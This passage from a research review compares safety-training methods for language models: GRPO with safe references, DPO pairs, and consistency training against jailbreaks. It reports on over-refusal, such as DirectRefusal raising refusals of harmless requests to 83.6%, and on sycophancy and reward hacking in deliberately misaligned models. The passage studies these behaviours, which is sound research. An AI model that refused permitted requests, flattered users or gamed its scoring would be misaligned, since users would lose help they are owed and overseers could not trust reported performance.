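Chen and colleagues, who found that half of the groups in ordinary GRPO safety training were entirely unsafe, add a safe answer from outside the group. For a harmful prompt x with a reference answer y* of T tokens, their objective is

J = J_GRPO + λ · (1/T) · Σ_t log π(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

The second term, with λ set to 1, makes the reference more probable whether or not the eight sampled answers differ. It applies to every harmful prompt, including those where some answers are already safe. The references come from Lee and colleagues' data, so the training combines context distillation with GRPO.

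The full method also has a filter, a separate reward for harmless prompts, and a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on those prompts. The filter keeps the 75% of answer pairs in each group with the largest gap in advantage. The table gives the average safety error on the same four benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Fine-tuning on Lee and colleagues' data | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
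| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 5.05% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 4.50% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 29.46% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 19.09% | 6.27% |

Qwen3-4B seems less safe after GRPO only because its share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. This looks like an unusual result, since the share fell on the other two harmful sets and GRPO lowered the StrongREJECT figure for the other three models. The full method's advantage is much more consistent. It also held up under four automated attacks on Qwen3-8B, which succeeded 1.3% of the time on average after the full method and 11.8% after GRPO.

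Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives the share of the model's sampled answers to harmful prompts that were safe.

| Version | Safety error | Refusals on XSTest | Safe sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 5.16% | 10.2% | 24.3% |
| Filter and references | 2.36% | 14.4% | 49.7% |
| Everything except references | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
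| Everything except the filter | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.6% |

Adding references to the filter more than halved the error and doubled the share of safe sampled answers. But the full method without references also reached 50% safe answers, and removing the filter hurt results slightly more than removing the references. Safe references help, but they don't account for most of the gain over GRPO.

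The error column also isn't entirely consistent. The 1.88% for the full method includes refusals, but the 2.36% in the second row must leave them out, because counting that row's 14.4% refusal rate as one of four equal parts would make the average at least 3.6%.

The study also tested NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO, which other researchers had developed to deal with lost or distorted advantages in other settings. Their safety error rates on Qwen3-8B were 16.1% to 16.5%, no better than GRPO's 15.5%. These methods change how the trainer scores answers but don't supply a safe answer, so the result fits the argument that a group of failures provides little information about what should replace them.

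Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO reached 12.5%. This two-stage approach did best in mathematics once Limozin and colleagues had fixed the software errors, but here it did worse than fine-tuning alone on Lee and colleagues' data. The choice of demonstrations therefore probably mattered more than the order of training.

### Preference pairs from the model and from others

A model that always fails a prompt can't supply a good preferred answer to that prompt for DPO. Another model could, but studies disagree on whether such off-policy answers help.

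*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on a fixed dataset and found that neither was always better. A Llama-3 model's own answers were three times as effective as the fixed dataset, while Zephyr's were only 0.4 times as effective. The proposed explanation is that a model needs varied data at an early stage of alignment to acquire a preference, and high-quality data at a later stage to refine it. A model that never shows a behaviour may be at the early stage for that behaviour even if it is otherwise well trained. The paper compared whole models, so applying its explanation to single behaviours is an extension.

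*More is Less* (2025) found that models trained with DPO on their own answers resisted jailbreaks better than models whose data included answers from people or other models. Using a stronger model's answers as the preferred ones made safety significantly worse, although performance on general tasks hardly changed. The training loss fell quickly on these pairs, which suggests that the model was learning something superficial. If every preferred answer comes from one model and every rejected answer from another, the model being trained can lower the loss by favouring the length, layout or stock phrases of the first model's answers, without learning anything about harm.

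Irpan and colleagues avoided this difference in source by using the model's response to the plain request as the preferred answer and its response to the jailbreak as the rejected one. DPO on these pairs often reduced successful attacks at least as much as supervised consistency training did, though it made the model less willing to answer harmless requests. Changing the prompt can therefore produce a good preferred answer for DPO without using another model.

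The evidence against training on other models' answers is weaker for supervised fine-tuning. Irpan and colleagues found that answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, were generally worse for reducing sycophancy than answers from the model being trained. For resisting jailbreaks, answers from the previous generation of Google models were sometimes better than the model's own and sometimes worse.

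Lee and colleagues trained the small DeepSeek model on safe answers from a Qwen3 model of similar size. The DeepSeek model's safety error fell by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 8.0 when it trained on its own answers, but its reasoning got worse. Training the Qwen3 model on DeepSeek's answers lowered its reasoning accuracy by 22.6 points. So training on another model's answers can improve safety, sometimes more than training on a model's own, but it may damage other abilities. The harm in *More is Less* may come largely from how DPO contrasts the two sources.

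### The cost in refused harmless requests

Refusal generalises easily, which helps with new harmful requests but can also cause over-refusal. For example, DirectRefusal, a method that trains models to refuse harmful requests without reasoning about them, raised refusals on XSTest from 5.2% to 83.6% for the smallest Qwen3 model. GRPO also raised them, from 0.4% to 25.6%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B. Mathematics has no close equivalent to over-refusal, because a model should solve easy problems as well as hard ones.

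Chen and colleagues reduce over-refusal by changing the reward for harmless prompts. A reward model gives each answer scores for safety, usefulness and honesty. On harmful prompts only the safety score counts, but on harmless ones the reward is

min(safety, average of all three)

Suppose a refusal scores 1.0 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.9 on all three. A reward for safety alone would favour the refusal, but this rule gives the refusal 0.6 and the helpful answer 0.9. Together with the penalty for changing behaviour on harmless prompts, the rule cut refusals on XSTest from 14.4% to 1.2% and kept the gain in safety.

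In their jailbreak experiment, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash only on refusals, and it became noticeably less helpful. After training on its own refusals, it answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, and attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time. They also trained the model's internal activations to match those for the plain prompt. That version answered 88.3% of the harmless requests, but 38.1% of attacks succeeded. They expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the loss of helpfulness, though they didn't test this.

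A good safety score can therefore mislead on its own. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents improve a model on HarmBench alone, methods that failed the check for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap to a perfect score, while those that passed closed 28.6%. Some of the rejected models answered only 6% of harmless requests. In a separate search covering ten failures on a 32-billion-parameter model, 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed the over-refusal check.

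Training against sycophancy has a similar risk, because a model can learn to contradict users even when they are right. To guard against this, the human proposal on deception called for cases in which the pressure favoured a true answer, about one for every four pressured prompts.

### When the plain prompt fails too

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested consistency training on models that were already misaligned. They fine-tuned open models to show particular failures and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the rate of bad behaviour for the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used.

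| Failure | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The rise in sycophancy does not necessarily contradict Irpan and colleagues' results, because the starting models differed. Irpan and colleagues' models usually answered plain prompts well. Africa and Mani had trained theirs to be sycophantic, and they say that its answers to plain prompts were often sycophantic too. This means q was low, so consistency training made the model give bad answers more consistently.

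This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The plain prompt in their example only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, so it contains no opinion for the model to agree with. The model may instead have carried over a habit of praise and confirmation. The average also makes the result for matching answers look more certain than it is, since sycophancy fell in 35% of those runs.

Across the methods that generate new training answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed in the versions with ordinary post-training. Most deployed models have had such training, so they may be at less risk. But a method aimed at one failure can evidently weaken behaviour that was good before. After consistency training, the average score for harmful compliance on StrongREJECT rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with an increase in 489 of 494 runs.

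Africa and Mani prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers from a model reduces misalignment if higher-scoring answers are less often misaligned, and increases it if they are more often misaligned. But if every candidate is misaligned, selection can't produce an aligned answer, so the trainer needs a different instruction or an answer from another source.

### Evidence on prompts with uniform alignment failure

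The remedies from mathematics have very uneven support in alignment. The table gives the closest tests of each.

| Remedy | Prompts the model failed repeatedly, in mathematics, code or puzzles | Closest test in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving prompts out | Effect on the discarded prompts not measured | Lee and colleagues' filter without an instruction, which didn't improve average safety |
| Different advantages for failures | Small or uncertain gains | Three methods no better than GRPO on average safety |
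| Exploration bonuses | Some new successes | Average rewards and win rates in preference training |
| Easier problems first | Large gains when the easier problems taught the right skill | No direct test |
| Demonstrations | More first successes during training | Safe references added to GRPO |
| Hints | Some unaided successes | Refusal instructions and plain versions of jailbreaks |

None of the alignment studies in the table first identified prompts that a model failed many times in a row and then reported how often it succeeded on them after training. Chen and colleagues came closest by tracking the share of all-unsafe groups during training, which was lowest with the full method. But some of those groups are all-unsafe only by chance, so the share can fall without any improvement on the prompts the model never handles safely. Irpan and colleagues selected prompts based on a single failure,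 and the model might have refused many of them on a second or third attempt.

Researchers could test this directly by sampling each alignment prompt perhaps 128 times and setting aside the prompts that got no acceptable answer. They could train the model on half of these prompts, using refusal instructions, demonstrations or easier prompts, and test it on the other half with no help. They would need to report separately the prompts that also failed with the refusal instruction, because context distillation has no good answer to train on for those prompts. They would also need to test the model on matching harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
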